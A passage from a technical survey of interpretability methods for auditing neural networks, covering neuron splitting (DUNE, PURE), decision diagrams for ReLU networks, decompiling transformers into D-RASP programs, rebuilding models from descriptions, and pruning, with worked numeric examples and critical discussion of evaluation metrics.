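If the neuron has an activation function, it must be applied after the subunits are summed. Take the input (1, −2, 0), which is possible when a neuron reads from the residual stream. The subunits give 4.5 and −5.5, which add up to −1, and ReLU turns this into 0, as in the original network. Applying ReLU to each subunit first would give 4.5 + 0 = 4.5. An auditor also has to be careful when reading the correct version, because the dog subunit has a high value of 4.5 on this input even though the neuron outputs 0.

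This problem doesn't arise in the transformers that Bağcı and colleagues studied, because there they split the outputs of W2, the second matrix of an MLP, which has no activation function after it. They call these outputs neurons, although each one is a coordinate of what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

### Two earlier ways to split a unit

DUNE builds on a method for convolutional networks. These image models have units called channels, each of which detects the same pattern everywhere in an image. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they average the previous layer's contributions to the channel over all the images. They treat the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the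 two averages is below 0.5. For the clock and cauliflower channel, it was 0.47.

They then make two copies of the channel and delete the cauliflower weights from one and the clock weights from the other. Weights that belong to neither concept in particular stay in both copies, so the sum counts them twice. A third, residual channel corrects this by holding only those weights and entering the sum with a weight of −1. With the numbers from the earlier example,

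(4, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 2) − (0, 0, 2) = (4, 3, 2).

Hesse and colleagues tested this on all the polysemantic channels they found in one late layer. On images of the first concept, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original channel's activation, and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second concept, the second new channel averaged 125%, and the first averaged −21%. The residual channel stayed close to zero.

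The main drawback for an auditor is that the method needs class labels, so it can only separate concepts that somebody has labeled. It also handles just two concepts at a time. DUNE uses clusters instead of labels, and it divides the common weights instead of duplicating them, so it needs no residual channel.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) also needs no labels, but it leaves the network unchanged. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most, computes how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation, and groups the images by these contributions into a fixed number of clusters, usually two. Each cluster is a "virtual" neuron. One neuron in ResNet-50 split into a virtual neuron for lipsticks and another for boars. When a new image activates the original neuron, the auditor computes the same contributions for that image and assigns it to the nearest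 cluster.

An auditor can therefore use PURE to find a possible reason why a neuron fired on a particular image, but PURE provides no boar subunit to switch off. PURE must also assign an image with both a lipstick and a boar to one cluster, whereas in DUNE the lipstick and boar subunits can be active at once.

Any splitting method can mistake one concept for two, a difficulty Dreyer and colleagues also ran into. They used CLIP, a model that compares images by their content, to check whether each cluster was coherent. For one neuron, CLIP separated dogs from toy windmills, but the neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which both dogs' ears and windmills have. Splitting the neuron would have hidden this shared feature from the auditor.

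### A random division is also exact

DUNE is exact only because the parts add up to the whole. An auditor could also divide (4, 3, 2) into (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 2), or into (104, 3, 2) and (−100, 0, 0), and the network's function would stay the same as long as the biases still added up to 1. The auditor could call the first part "dogs" and the second "violins", and comparing outputs would never reveal a mistake.

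Splitting a neuron with n inputs into K parts leaves (K − 1)·(n + 1) numbers free, because the last part has to make up the difference for each weight and for the bias. In the layer that Bağcı and colleagues studied most, which has 3,072 inputs, splitting one neuron into eight parts leaves 21,511 numbers free, and the outputs are exactly the same whatever values they take.

Exactness is still useful because it means adding the subunits hasn't changed the model under audit. But it isn't evidence that the labels are right. Showing that requires tests that a random division would fail.

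### Comparison on an image model

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main comparison on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. They split its neurons into about eight times as many subunits (an expansion factor of 8) and used the same factor for several sparse autoencoders and a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate the layer. All the methods used patches from the ImageNet training images, and the researchers tested them on separate images.

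Accuracy and R² measure how closely the rebuilt layer matches the original. Accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly when it uses the rebuilt layer, and R² is the share of the original layer's variance that the rebuilt values recover. The C-Score and SIM@1 measure how readable the units are. The C-Score is the similarity of a unit's 100 most activating images in DINOv2's own representation. For SIM@1, the researchers choose the one concept that best describes a unit, use a separate model to estimate how strongly that concept appears in new images, and correlate these estimates with the unit's real activations. Stability measures how similar the units are across repeated runs of the method on the same data. All figures are percentages.

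| Units | Accuracy | R² | C-Score | SIM@1 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3 | 100 | 36.2 | 10.5 | – |
| DUNE | 84.3 | 100 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 91.7 |
| Random division | 84.3 | 100 | 35.7 | 13.4 | – |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9 | 90.3 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 78.1 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 81.3 | 84.8 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 86.9 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 84.3 | 99.97 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 13.4 |
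| Transcoder | 79.7 | 82.2 | 35.8 | 17.2 | 65.1 |

The random division has accuracy and R² as good as DUNE's, which follows from the algebra. But its C-Score is no better than that of the original neurons, and its SIM@1 is only slightly higher. DUNE's gains in readability therefore come from the clusters rather than from simply having more units.

DUNE's advantage in readability is less clear against the best autoencoders. It beats the Archetypal autoencoder by about one point on SIM@1, and DUNE's own score varied by almost that much between samples of the data. Bağcı and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to compare units by their top images. Semi-NMF, an older method that breaks activations into additive components, won 78% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 67%. However, Semi-NMF recovered only 57% of the variance.

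A SIM@1 of 34 is also modest in absolute terms. It means an average correlation of 0.34, so a one-concept label explains roughly an eighth of the variation in a typical subunit's activity.

The C-Score can also mislead when used alone. In another experiment, Bağcı and colleagues clustered the layer's activations directly and used the centre of each cluster as a feature. These features had a C-Score of 80, well above DUNE's, but a SIM@1 of only 26. Their C-Score was probably high because the metric measures similarity in the same space that the researchers clustered.

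DUNE's stability score is hard to compare with the others. The autoencoders started from different random weights in each run, but DUNE has no random start. Repeating it on the same data therefore tests only small variations in the clustering. An auditor would learn more about whether the subunits are real by repeating it on different images.

The results also depend on the model. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE raised SIM@1 only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0.

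### Removing a concept from image captions

If a subunit represents a concept, switching it off should remove that concept and little else. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, using 2,955 pairs, each made up of an image and an object named in the model's caption.

For each pair, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and estimated how much each subunit pushed the answer towards yes. They then changed the values of the subunits that pushed it most and had the model write a new caption. A language model judged whether the object was gone from the new caption, and they counted how many of the original caption's other objects remained.

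DUNE's best setting turned off every subunit that supported a "yes" answer. It removed the object in 69% of cases and kept 56% of the other objects. The best autoencoder setting removed 53% and kept 60%, and the best setting for the original neurons removed 55% and kept 41%. The researchers multiplied the two rates to score each method, which gave DUNE 39%, the best autoencoder 32% and the original neurons 23%.

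This is better evidence than a set of similar-looking images, because it shows the subunits affect what the model does. But even in DUNE's best setting, the new captions dropped nearly half of the other objects. The test also doesn't check labels directly, because the researchers chose the subunits by their effect on the answer. They compared DUNE with the original neurons and four autoencoders, but not with a random division, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from having smaller pieces to switch off.

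Once an auditor switches off a subunit, the model is no longer an exact rewrite of the original. The experiment is still informative about the original, because it amounts to removing some of the original neuron's incoming weights.

### Results on language models

The appendix to DUNE reports tests on two small language models, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and Qwen3 with 600 million. Bağcı and colleagues split neurons into an average of about 25 subunits each. As expected, the models' next-token predictions didn't change.

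The readability results are weaker for text than for images. In one test, called Intruder, a language model sees four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 20%. In layer 16 of Gemma, the original neurons scored 20.3%, DUNE 20.8% and the best transcoder 32.3%. In another test, a language model writes a description of a unit and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the unit. The original neurons scored 62.1, DUNE 75.9 and the best autoencoder 80.7.

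DUNE did better when the researchers counted only strong activations. With a threshold of 25% of each unit's maximum, its score on the description test rose to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. With a threshold of 75%, its Intruder score rose to 38.3, although one autoencoder reached 42.6. DUNE also had the best score for predicting how strongly a unit activates in layer 16 of Gemma, but not in another Gemma layer or in Qwen.

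This is probably because most DUNE subunits are slightly active most of the time. Every subunit gets a share of the weights that don't clearly belong to one cluster, so almost any input activates it slightly. Labels for DUNE subunits are therefore more reliable for strong activations, and an auditor who reports a label should state the activation threshold above which it applies.

One Gemma neuron had the automatic description "mathematical limits and infinity" but also responded to a passage about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant. DUNE split it into 24 subunits. Of the six with published descriptions, one responds to copyright notices, another to sports statistics and a third to words for wailing.

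### Better evidence that a label is right

Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that auditors should hold this evidence to a high standard. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also reports that autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those for a trained transformer.

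DUNE beat its random control by a much wider margin, but that control was easier to beat because a random division learns nothing, while the autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues could still learn with their remaining parts. A harder test would be to run all of DUNE on a copy of the network with random weights. If the subunits looked just as coherent, their coherence would come from the images and be little evidence of what the network had learned.

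The choice of measure matters too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several measures on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Scores based on matching units to human annotations fell sharply without training. Some other scores hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

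Researchers who break up the weights of a whole network have a more direct test. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the parts should add up to the original weights, but they should also be simple, and the few most important parts on any given input should be able to produce the network's output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also looks for a division in which each input needs as few parts as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses separate terms for parts that add up to the weights (parameter-faithfulness) and parts that reflect how the network works (mechanistic faithfulness).

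An auditor can apply the same idea to a single neuron. If a subunit is the dog part, it should account for nearly all of the neuron's value on pictures of dogs, and removing the other subunits should hardly affect the output. In the worked example, the dog subunit supplies 5.5 of the 7 and the violin subunit supplies the other 1.5, so this division only partly passes the test, while the division into (104, 3, 2) and (−100, 0, 0) fails badly.

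The method could also be tested on data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, and in their more realistic setting three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. Small networks could be used to test DUNE in the same way. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained networks to recover 512 known features and found that networks with the same loss differed greatly in how many of their neurons responded to just one feature. An auditor could split the neurons of a highly polysemantic network and count how many subunits match a true feature.

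### Limits of splitting one neuron at a time

DUNE currently works on linear layers and on 1×1 convolutions, which act as a linear layer at each point of an image. Bağcı and colleagues leave attention heads to future work. DUNE's subunits are dense and sometimes negative, as the worked example shows, so an auditor can't treat them as simply on or off. Splitting the DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, but each layer only has to be split once, and the researchers hadn't optimised their code.

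Because DUNE handles each neuron separately, many neurons may end up with a subunit for the same concept. Deleting the duplicates would make the layer smaller but would make the rewrite inexact. An auditor can instead keep them all and give them a shared label.

Some structure may not be visible in single neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for groups of directions that they could disable separately. In language models, this separated syntax from meaning, even though the two used overlapping sets of neurons. An auditor with a list of subunits for each neuron would have to assemble such a group by hand.

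In transformers, the subunits that DUNE finds probably also depend on the choice of axes. DUNE splits the coordinates that an MLP writes to the residual stream, so rotating the stream first would change which coordinates it splits. Comparing the subunits before and after a rotation would show which concepts depend on the original axes.

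## Translating a network into a program or decision diagram

Translation replaces the network with something people already know how to follow, such as a set of if-then rules or a short program. Splitting or rotating neurons still leaves an auditor with a network to read weight by weight.

### Regions where a ReLU network is linear

A ReLU neuron is on when it passes its input through and off when it returns zero. Once an auditor knows which neurons are on, only additions and multiplications by fixed weights remain. The output is then a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + 2·h2 has four such functions:

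- both neurons on: y = 3·x1 − x2
- only h1 on: y = x1 + x2
- only h2 on: y = 2·x1 − 2·x2
- both neurons off: y = 0

The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 divide the input plane into four regions, one for each function. At (3, 1) both neurons are on, so the function for that region gives 3·3 − 1 = 8, as before.

*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) explains how to find the function that a ReLU network of any depth computes within one region. The auditor sets the weights leaving every inactive neuron to zero and multiplies the resulting matrices together. In a deeper network, the boundary where a neuron switches on can bend wherever an earlier neuron switches. This makes the regions harder to picture, but the function inside each one is still linear.

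### A decision diagram for XOR

In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) arrange the network's linear regions into a diagram they call a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS). It works like a decision tree in which each inner node tests a linear inequality and each leaf holds the linear function for the inputs that reach it.

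Their example is XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two neurons extends it to all numbers between 0 and 1 by computing |x1 − x2|:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

To build the diagram, they use symbolic execution, which means running the network with the letters x1 and x2 in place of numbers and following both possibilities at each ReLU. One path goes like this:

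1. The first layer computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1.
2. Suppose h1 is on. This requires x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and the first value stays as it is.
3. Suppose h2 is off. This requires x2 − x1 < 0, and the second value becomes 0.
4. The output is x1 − x2, for all inputs with x1 > x2.

The input (1, 0) follows this path and gives 1. If h1 is off and h2 is on, the output is x2 − x1, for all inputs with x1 < x2. Both neurons count as on only when x1 = x2, where the output is 0, and they can never both be off. The network therefore reduces to a single test:

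if x1 ≥ x2, return x1 − x2; otherwise return x2 − x1.

Schlüter and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network, the diagram and the network agree on every input. Each path through the diagram matches a pattern of which neurons are on and off, but each leaf merges all the neurons into one function, so the correspondence is coarse. Two networks that compute |x1 − x2| in different ways can end up with the same diagram, which means the diagram supports claims about outputs better than claims about mechanisms.

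An auditor can also compare two models by subtracting one diagram from the other. Schlüter and colleagues did this with two larger networks trained on XOR, which had the same architecture but different training settings. Both networks are nearly correct at the four corners of the input square, the only points where XOR defines an answer, so a test there would have missed the differences the researchers found. The difference diagram shows that the outputs differ by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. When the researchers converted the outputs to labels using a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed along the borders between the two classes.

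### Why the diagrams grow too large

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Most of them never occur if the network has only two inputs. For example, ten neurons in one layer correspond to ten lines that divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns occur. Every pattern can occur when a layer has more inputs than neurons. A layer of 100 neurons that takes a 784-pixel image as input can have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

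In *The power of typed affine decision structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) treat complete diagrams as out of reach even for medium-sized networks. They wanted to show that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer, using MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They drew the diagram only for images close to a given one. The diagram is exact for those images, but this approach worked only for quite small networks.

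Nolte and colleagues then restricted the search further, to changes along a few principal components of the images. This search can find a change that fools the network, but it can't prove that none exists. To get proofs, they put a compression step in front of the network that reduces every image to a few principal components. The proofs cover all images but apply only to the modified network. They consider this acceptable because a network's usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are. An auditor can accept it only if the developer deploys the modified network.

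Two other approaches reduce the number of regions an auditor must handle. Schlüter and Nolte (2023), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, turn the network into a program of if-then-else branches and linear arithmetic and execute it only partially, which limits the growth in the number of paths. Knauth collects the linear functions of a trained deep network, uses them as the neurons of a new network with one hidden layer, and refits the output weights. The new network is easier to read but only approximates the original.

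A diagram can be hard to read for reasons other than its size. Schlüter and colleagues describe their method as trading size for transparency, and each step is simple. But for MNIST, a single inequality can involve 784 weights, and a person who follows one path correctly may still not understand why the diagram classifies the image as a seven.

### The operations of D-RASP

Transformers need another kind of translation because their functions don't consist of flat pieces. Their attention weights come from exponentials, and many transformers also use GELU. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* uses a dialect of RASP called D-RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

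Every program starts with two variables, token and pos. At each position, token is a list with a 1 for the token found there and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The variable pos marks the position's number in the same way. The program builds further variables with these operations:

- **Select** gives a score to each pair of positions. If q and k are variables and A is a matrix, the score that position i gives to position s is q(i)ᵀ·A·k(s). A simpler form leaves out q and scores each position s by itself.
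- **Aggregate** adds up the scores from one or more selectors and turns them into weights that are positive and sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of a variable over position i and all earlier positions.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function to one or more variables at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- **Project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to give each possible next token a score. The program adds up these scores to make its prediction.

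Without a selector, `aggregate` gives every position the same weight. After the text "a b b", applying it to `token` returns each token's share of the text so far, which is 1/3 for "a" and 2/3 for "b".

### One attention head as four selectors

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position is E·token + P·pos, where the matrix E holds the token vectors and P holds the position vectors. An attention head compares the stream at position i with the stream at position s through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. Since each stream is a sum of two terms, multiplying out the comparison gives four terms, each of which is a selector.

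| Variable at position i (q) | Variable at position s (k) | Matrix A | Meaning of a large entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·E | A certain token attends to another |
| token | pos | Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·P | A certain token attends to a certain position |
| pos | token | Pᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·E | A certain position attends to a certain token |
| pos | pos | Pᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·P | A certain position attends to another |

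The head then needs two aggregates, one that averages token and one that averages pos. Both use the sum of all four selectors as their scores. The head's contribution to the stream is a fixed linear function of the two averages.

The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens and positions, so an auditor can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a". Rotating the residual stream leaves all four matrices unchanged, because the rotation cancels.

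### An exact program with thousands or millions of lines

The paper's main theorem covers transformers built like GPT-2 in which layer normalization is linear. The researchers can use the weights of any such transformer to derive a D-RASP program that computes the same function. They also give a linear map from the program's variables to the residual stream at every layer.

In an ordinary transformer, the division in layer normalization isn't linear. The theorem assumes that dividing by a constant instead would leave the output unchanged. Fine-tuning can bring language models close to this condition. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* fits the constants to each trained model and checks how often its predictions stay the same. The translation is therefore exact for a copy of the model that uses these constants, but only approximate for the original.

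The program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, because it has a separate variable for each route information can take through the network. Suppose a model has four heads per layer and starts with two variables. In the first layer, each head makes an averaged copy of both, and the MLP adds one more, which brings the total to 11. The total is 56 after the second layer and 281 after the third. In the fourth layer, each head needs a selector for every pair of those 281 variables, so the four heads together need more than 300,000 lines.

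The whole program has 331,700 lines by the paper's formula. The paper gives 16,201,616 because it also counts the lines needed to split each MLP into separate operations with one input each. The split makes the MLPs easier to read but is approximate. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its program would have more than 10²⁶ lines even without the split.

### Shortening the program

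The second stage of decompilation makes the program short enough to read, and from this stage on the rewrite is deliberately approximate. The stage starts with causal pruning, which deletes the parts of the program that have little effect on the output.

The researchers attach a gate to each connection in the model. Closing a gate replaces the value passing through it with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. They train the gates and constants together to keep the output close to the original's while leaving as few gates open as possible. Each connection between heads and MLPs stands for many lines of the program, so they prune these whole connections first to avoid writing out the full program. They then prune individual routes, and finally individual selectors.

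Next, they try to replace what is left with primitives, which are simple operations from a hand-written library. One primitive for MLPs leaves its input unchanged, and another turns the largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0. The primitives for selectors are matrices, including one that attends to matching tokens and one that attends to the previous position. If no primitive fits a matrix, they simplify it by pushing its entries towards zero or whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, a person has to inspect its inputs and outputs.

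The researchers measure closeness by match accuracy, the share of sampled inputs on which the program and the original make the same prediction at every position that counts. They consider a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they chose by common sense. This degree of sameness is sampled agreement with δ = 0.1.

Some of the published programs fall below even this threshold, because the count of successes uses match accuracy after pruning, and substituting primitives can lower that accuracy. In one task, the model has to find the more common bit in each of three interleaved sequences. The pruned program for one such model matched it on 92% of inputs, but the version with primitives did so on only 80%. This program is an exception, as average match accuracy across all decompiled models was 95% after the last step.

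The programs also still leave a person much to interpret, because primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

### Results on 28 tasks

The researchers trained transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, in which the model must predict which symbols may come next. For each task, the researchers tried many settings and kept the model that did best on long inputs.

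| Tasks | Best model works on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Best model fails on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Choosing the best model for each task overstates the success rate an auditor should expect. The researchers trained ten models with different random starts for each of the eight successful tasks, and could decompile 56 of the 80. For a counting task, they could decompile only one of the ten.

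Where pruning succeeded, it often made the program much shorter. The researchers decompiled two models that name the most frequent character in a string, one with a single layer and one with four. The initial programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively, and pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which compute each character's share and predict the character with the largest share.

Another short program comes from a model trained on nested brackets. The symbol a opens a bracket, b closes one, and brackets may be at most four deep. At each point the model has to say whether an a, a b or the end of the string may come next. The whole program is:

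```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of a, b and the marker that starts every string. The second uses a function to score each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth turns each score into a yes or no.

The bracket depth is the number of a's minus the number of b's, but the first line gives only each symbol's share. The start marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the other shares by its share gives the counts. After the marker and "a a b", the shares are 0.25 for the marker, 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b, so the depth is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = 1. By the rule the researchers read off the second line, an a may follow because the depth is below 4, a b may follow because the depth is above 0, and the string may not end because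 the depth isn't 0.

That rule is partly an interpretation, because no primitive matched the function in the second line and the researchers illustrate its behaviour with 11 sample inputs instead. The rule is also always right, whereas the original model makes a mistake on 1.7% of strings of 101 to 150 tokens, so an auditor who reported the rule as the model's behaviour would leave out all the model's errors.

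The programs for copying a string in which every token is different match a previously proposed mechanism. At each position, a first attention step records the previous token. A second step finds the position whose previous token matches the current token, and retrieves the token there, which is the next one to output. The researchers found two quite different programs for copying strings in which tokens repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, so a task doesn't always determine the program.

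### Models that could not be decompiled

Every model failed at longer inputs on some tasks, including binary addition and parity, which asks whether a string has an even number of ones. The researchers could not decompile any of the models trained on these tasks. They also could not decompile unfinished models. One checkpoint of a copying model was right on 99.9% of inputs of up to 50 tokens and on 81% of the longest ones, but they could decompile only the finished model.

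The researchers suggest that such models have no short program to find, which fits earlier work linking short RASP programs to success on longer inputs. Decompilation may also have failed because the programs had to match the original model on long inputs, where its behaviour may be erratic. To test this, the researchers repeated the first stage of pruning, using only short inputs, on six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. Three of the six became decompilable. However, the resulting programs can't explain these models' failures on long inputs, because they no longer match the models there.

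A model that can't be decompiled may still work on unfamiliar inputs. Models for five formal languages worked on longer inputs but couldn't be decompiled, mainly because they needed ordinary layer normalization. Decompilation succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for brackets nested up to three deep.

The method works best on models that already behave well on unfamiliar inputs, but auditors have more reason to examine models that don't. It also applies only to small models, each trained on one task. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

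### Short programs in exchange for exactness

Exact diagrams and exact D-RASP programs become too large for much the same reason. They list every way the network's parts can combine, whether or not it ever makes a difference. Short programs leave out the combinations that make little difference, but the auditor can judge which combinations these are only on the inputs used for pruning.

An inexact translation always lacks a proof that it matches the original network, but it may still show no loss of agreement in tests. For finding the more common of two bits, the short program matched the original to within rounding on all sampled inputs, though nobody has proved that it does so on every input. A short program is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about the original model, which the auditor can test by looking for inputs where the two disagree.

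### Rebuilding a model from a description

After reading a program, an auditor will usually summarize it in plain language, and the summary may leave out something important. One check is to ask someone who has never seen the model to rebuild it from the summary.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The agent set every weight in code, without training. An agent then described the best model for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session, given only the description and the task, wrote a new model.

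The rebuilt models got every test example right on all 13 algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks, they were on average about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the descriptions were sufficient. The agent had also reached 100% in all 26 of its original runs on these tasks, which started without a description, so a fresh session probably didn't need one. Mehta and colleagues therefore compared the rebuilt models with control models that agents wrote without descriptions. On algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while the control models had 2,043 times as many. On language tasks, the rebuilt models' predictions correlated at 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for the control models. The descriptions clearly contained some information about how the originals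 work, but on language tasks they were far from complete.

The agents wrote these models to be transparent from the start, and their instructions favoured weights with a structure people can understand. The results therefore don't show that 200 words would be enough for a trained network, or even for a program decompiled from one.

One of the models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). From (12, 8) it goes to (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and the answer is 4. The model repeats this step 1,000 times, which is enough for the three-digit numbers in the test. Given 5,000 and 1, it would only get as far as (4,000, 1). Someone who read a description of the method that left out the number of repetitions would build a model that is correct on the test but wrongly predicts what the original does on larger numbers.

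An auditor who uses this check on a trained model should therefore compare the rebuilt model with the original on inputs that the original gets wrong. A competent builder can get the right answers just by knowing the task, but is unlikely to reproduce the original's mistakes unless the description explains them.

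## Pruning and fine-tuning a model into a simpler form

Pruning means deleting parts of a network. Engineers mostly prune models so that they take less compute to run, but a network with fewer parts might also be easier to interpret. The word covers three operations. Deleting parts that never affect the output is an exact rewrite, deleting parts that affect it slightly is an approximate one, and deleting parts and then retraining the rest produces a new model.

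### Three operations called pruning

The small network from earlier has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + 2·h2. If x1 always lies between 0 and 1, and x2 between 2 and 4, then x1 − x2 is never above −1, so h2 is always 0 and an auditor can delete it. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, the ReLU in h1 has no effect and can be removed too. The network shrinks to y = x1 + x2, which is exact for inputs in that range but not for all others.

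*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls neurons like these "stable" and finds them all by solving a single optimization problem. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also assumes the inputs come from a bounded set. The auditor needs a proof of stability, because a neuron that stays on in every test may still switch off on another input. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives the error from wrongly treating a neuron as always on. If the neuron has outgoing weight o and receives a sum z, its contribution is off by −o·ReLU(−z). For h1 at (−3, 1), z is −2 and o is 1, so the output is 2 too low.

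For an example of approximate deletion, suppose the weight on h2 were 0.05 instead of 2. If both inputs lie between 0 and 4, h2 is at most 4, so deleting it changes the output by at most 0.2.

The effect of pruning on a large network depends heavily on which weights are removed. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which can be a mistake when inputs differ in size. A weight of 0.1 on an input of about 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 1 on an input of about 0.1 contributes 0.1, yet magnitude pruning would remove the first weight before the second. Wanda avoids this by ranking weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their input. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed half the weights of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning.

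Engineers often repair the damage by retraining (fine-tuning) the remaining weights. Suppose they delete h2 from the original small network and retrain the remaining neuron on two inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The network y = ReLU(2.5·x1 + 0.5·x2) fits both perfectly.

| Input | Original | h2 deleted | h2 deleted, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 6 |

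Retraining corrected the error at (3, 1) but created a new one at (2, 2), which wasn't in the training data. The surviving neuron used to add the two inputs, but after retraining it gives x1 five times as much weight as x2.

### Readable units in pruned image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) ran an early test of whether pruning makes a network more readable. They pruned ResNet-50 in rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and training the network again. This method removes connections but no units, so a pruned network could still have as many readable units as the original.

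They measured readability with network dissection, the technique used in the AlexNet rotation experiment. It marks the image regions where a unit is most active and compares them with regions people have labelled with a concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together, and a unit counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05 for some concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 10 pixels.

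Among 2,048 units in the late layers, the number that were interpretable stayed about the same until pruning left only 16.8% of the weights. With further pruning, the number fell along with accuracy, so accuracy looked like a good guide to when pruning would start to harm interpretability.

The number of interpretable units stayed steady, but many units stopped matching their original concepts. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only about 56% of the old labels still applied, although accuracy had dropped by about one percentage point.

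Later studies disagree about whether pruning makes networks easier to interpret, partly because they measure different things. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automated interpretability score in the image classifier GoogLeNet. Some networks with extremely low accuracy still scored well, so the score is weak evidence of whether a person could understand correct decisions. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning can focus a network on the parts of an image people find relevant, while heavy pruning makes its concepts less coherent. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) also found levels of pruning that improved interpretability, but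 these depended heavily on architecture and size.

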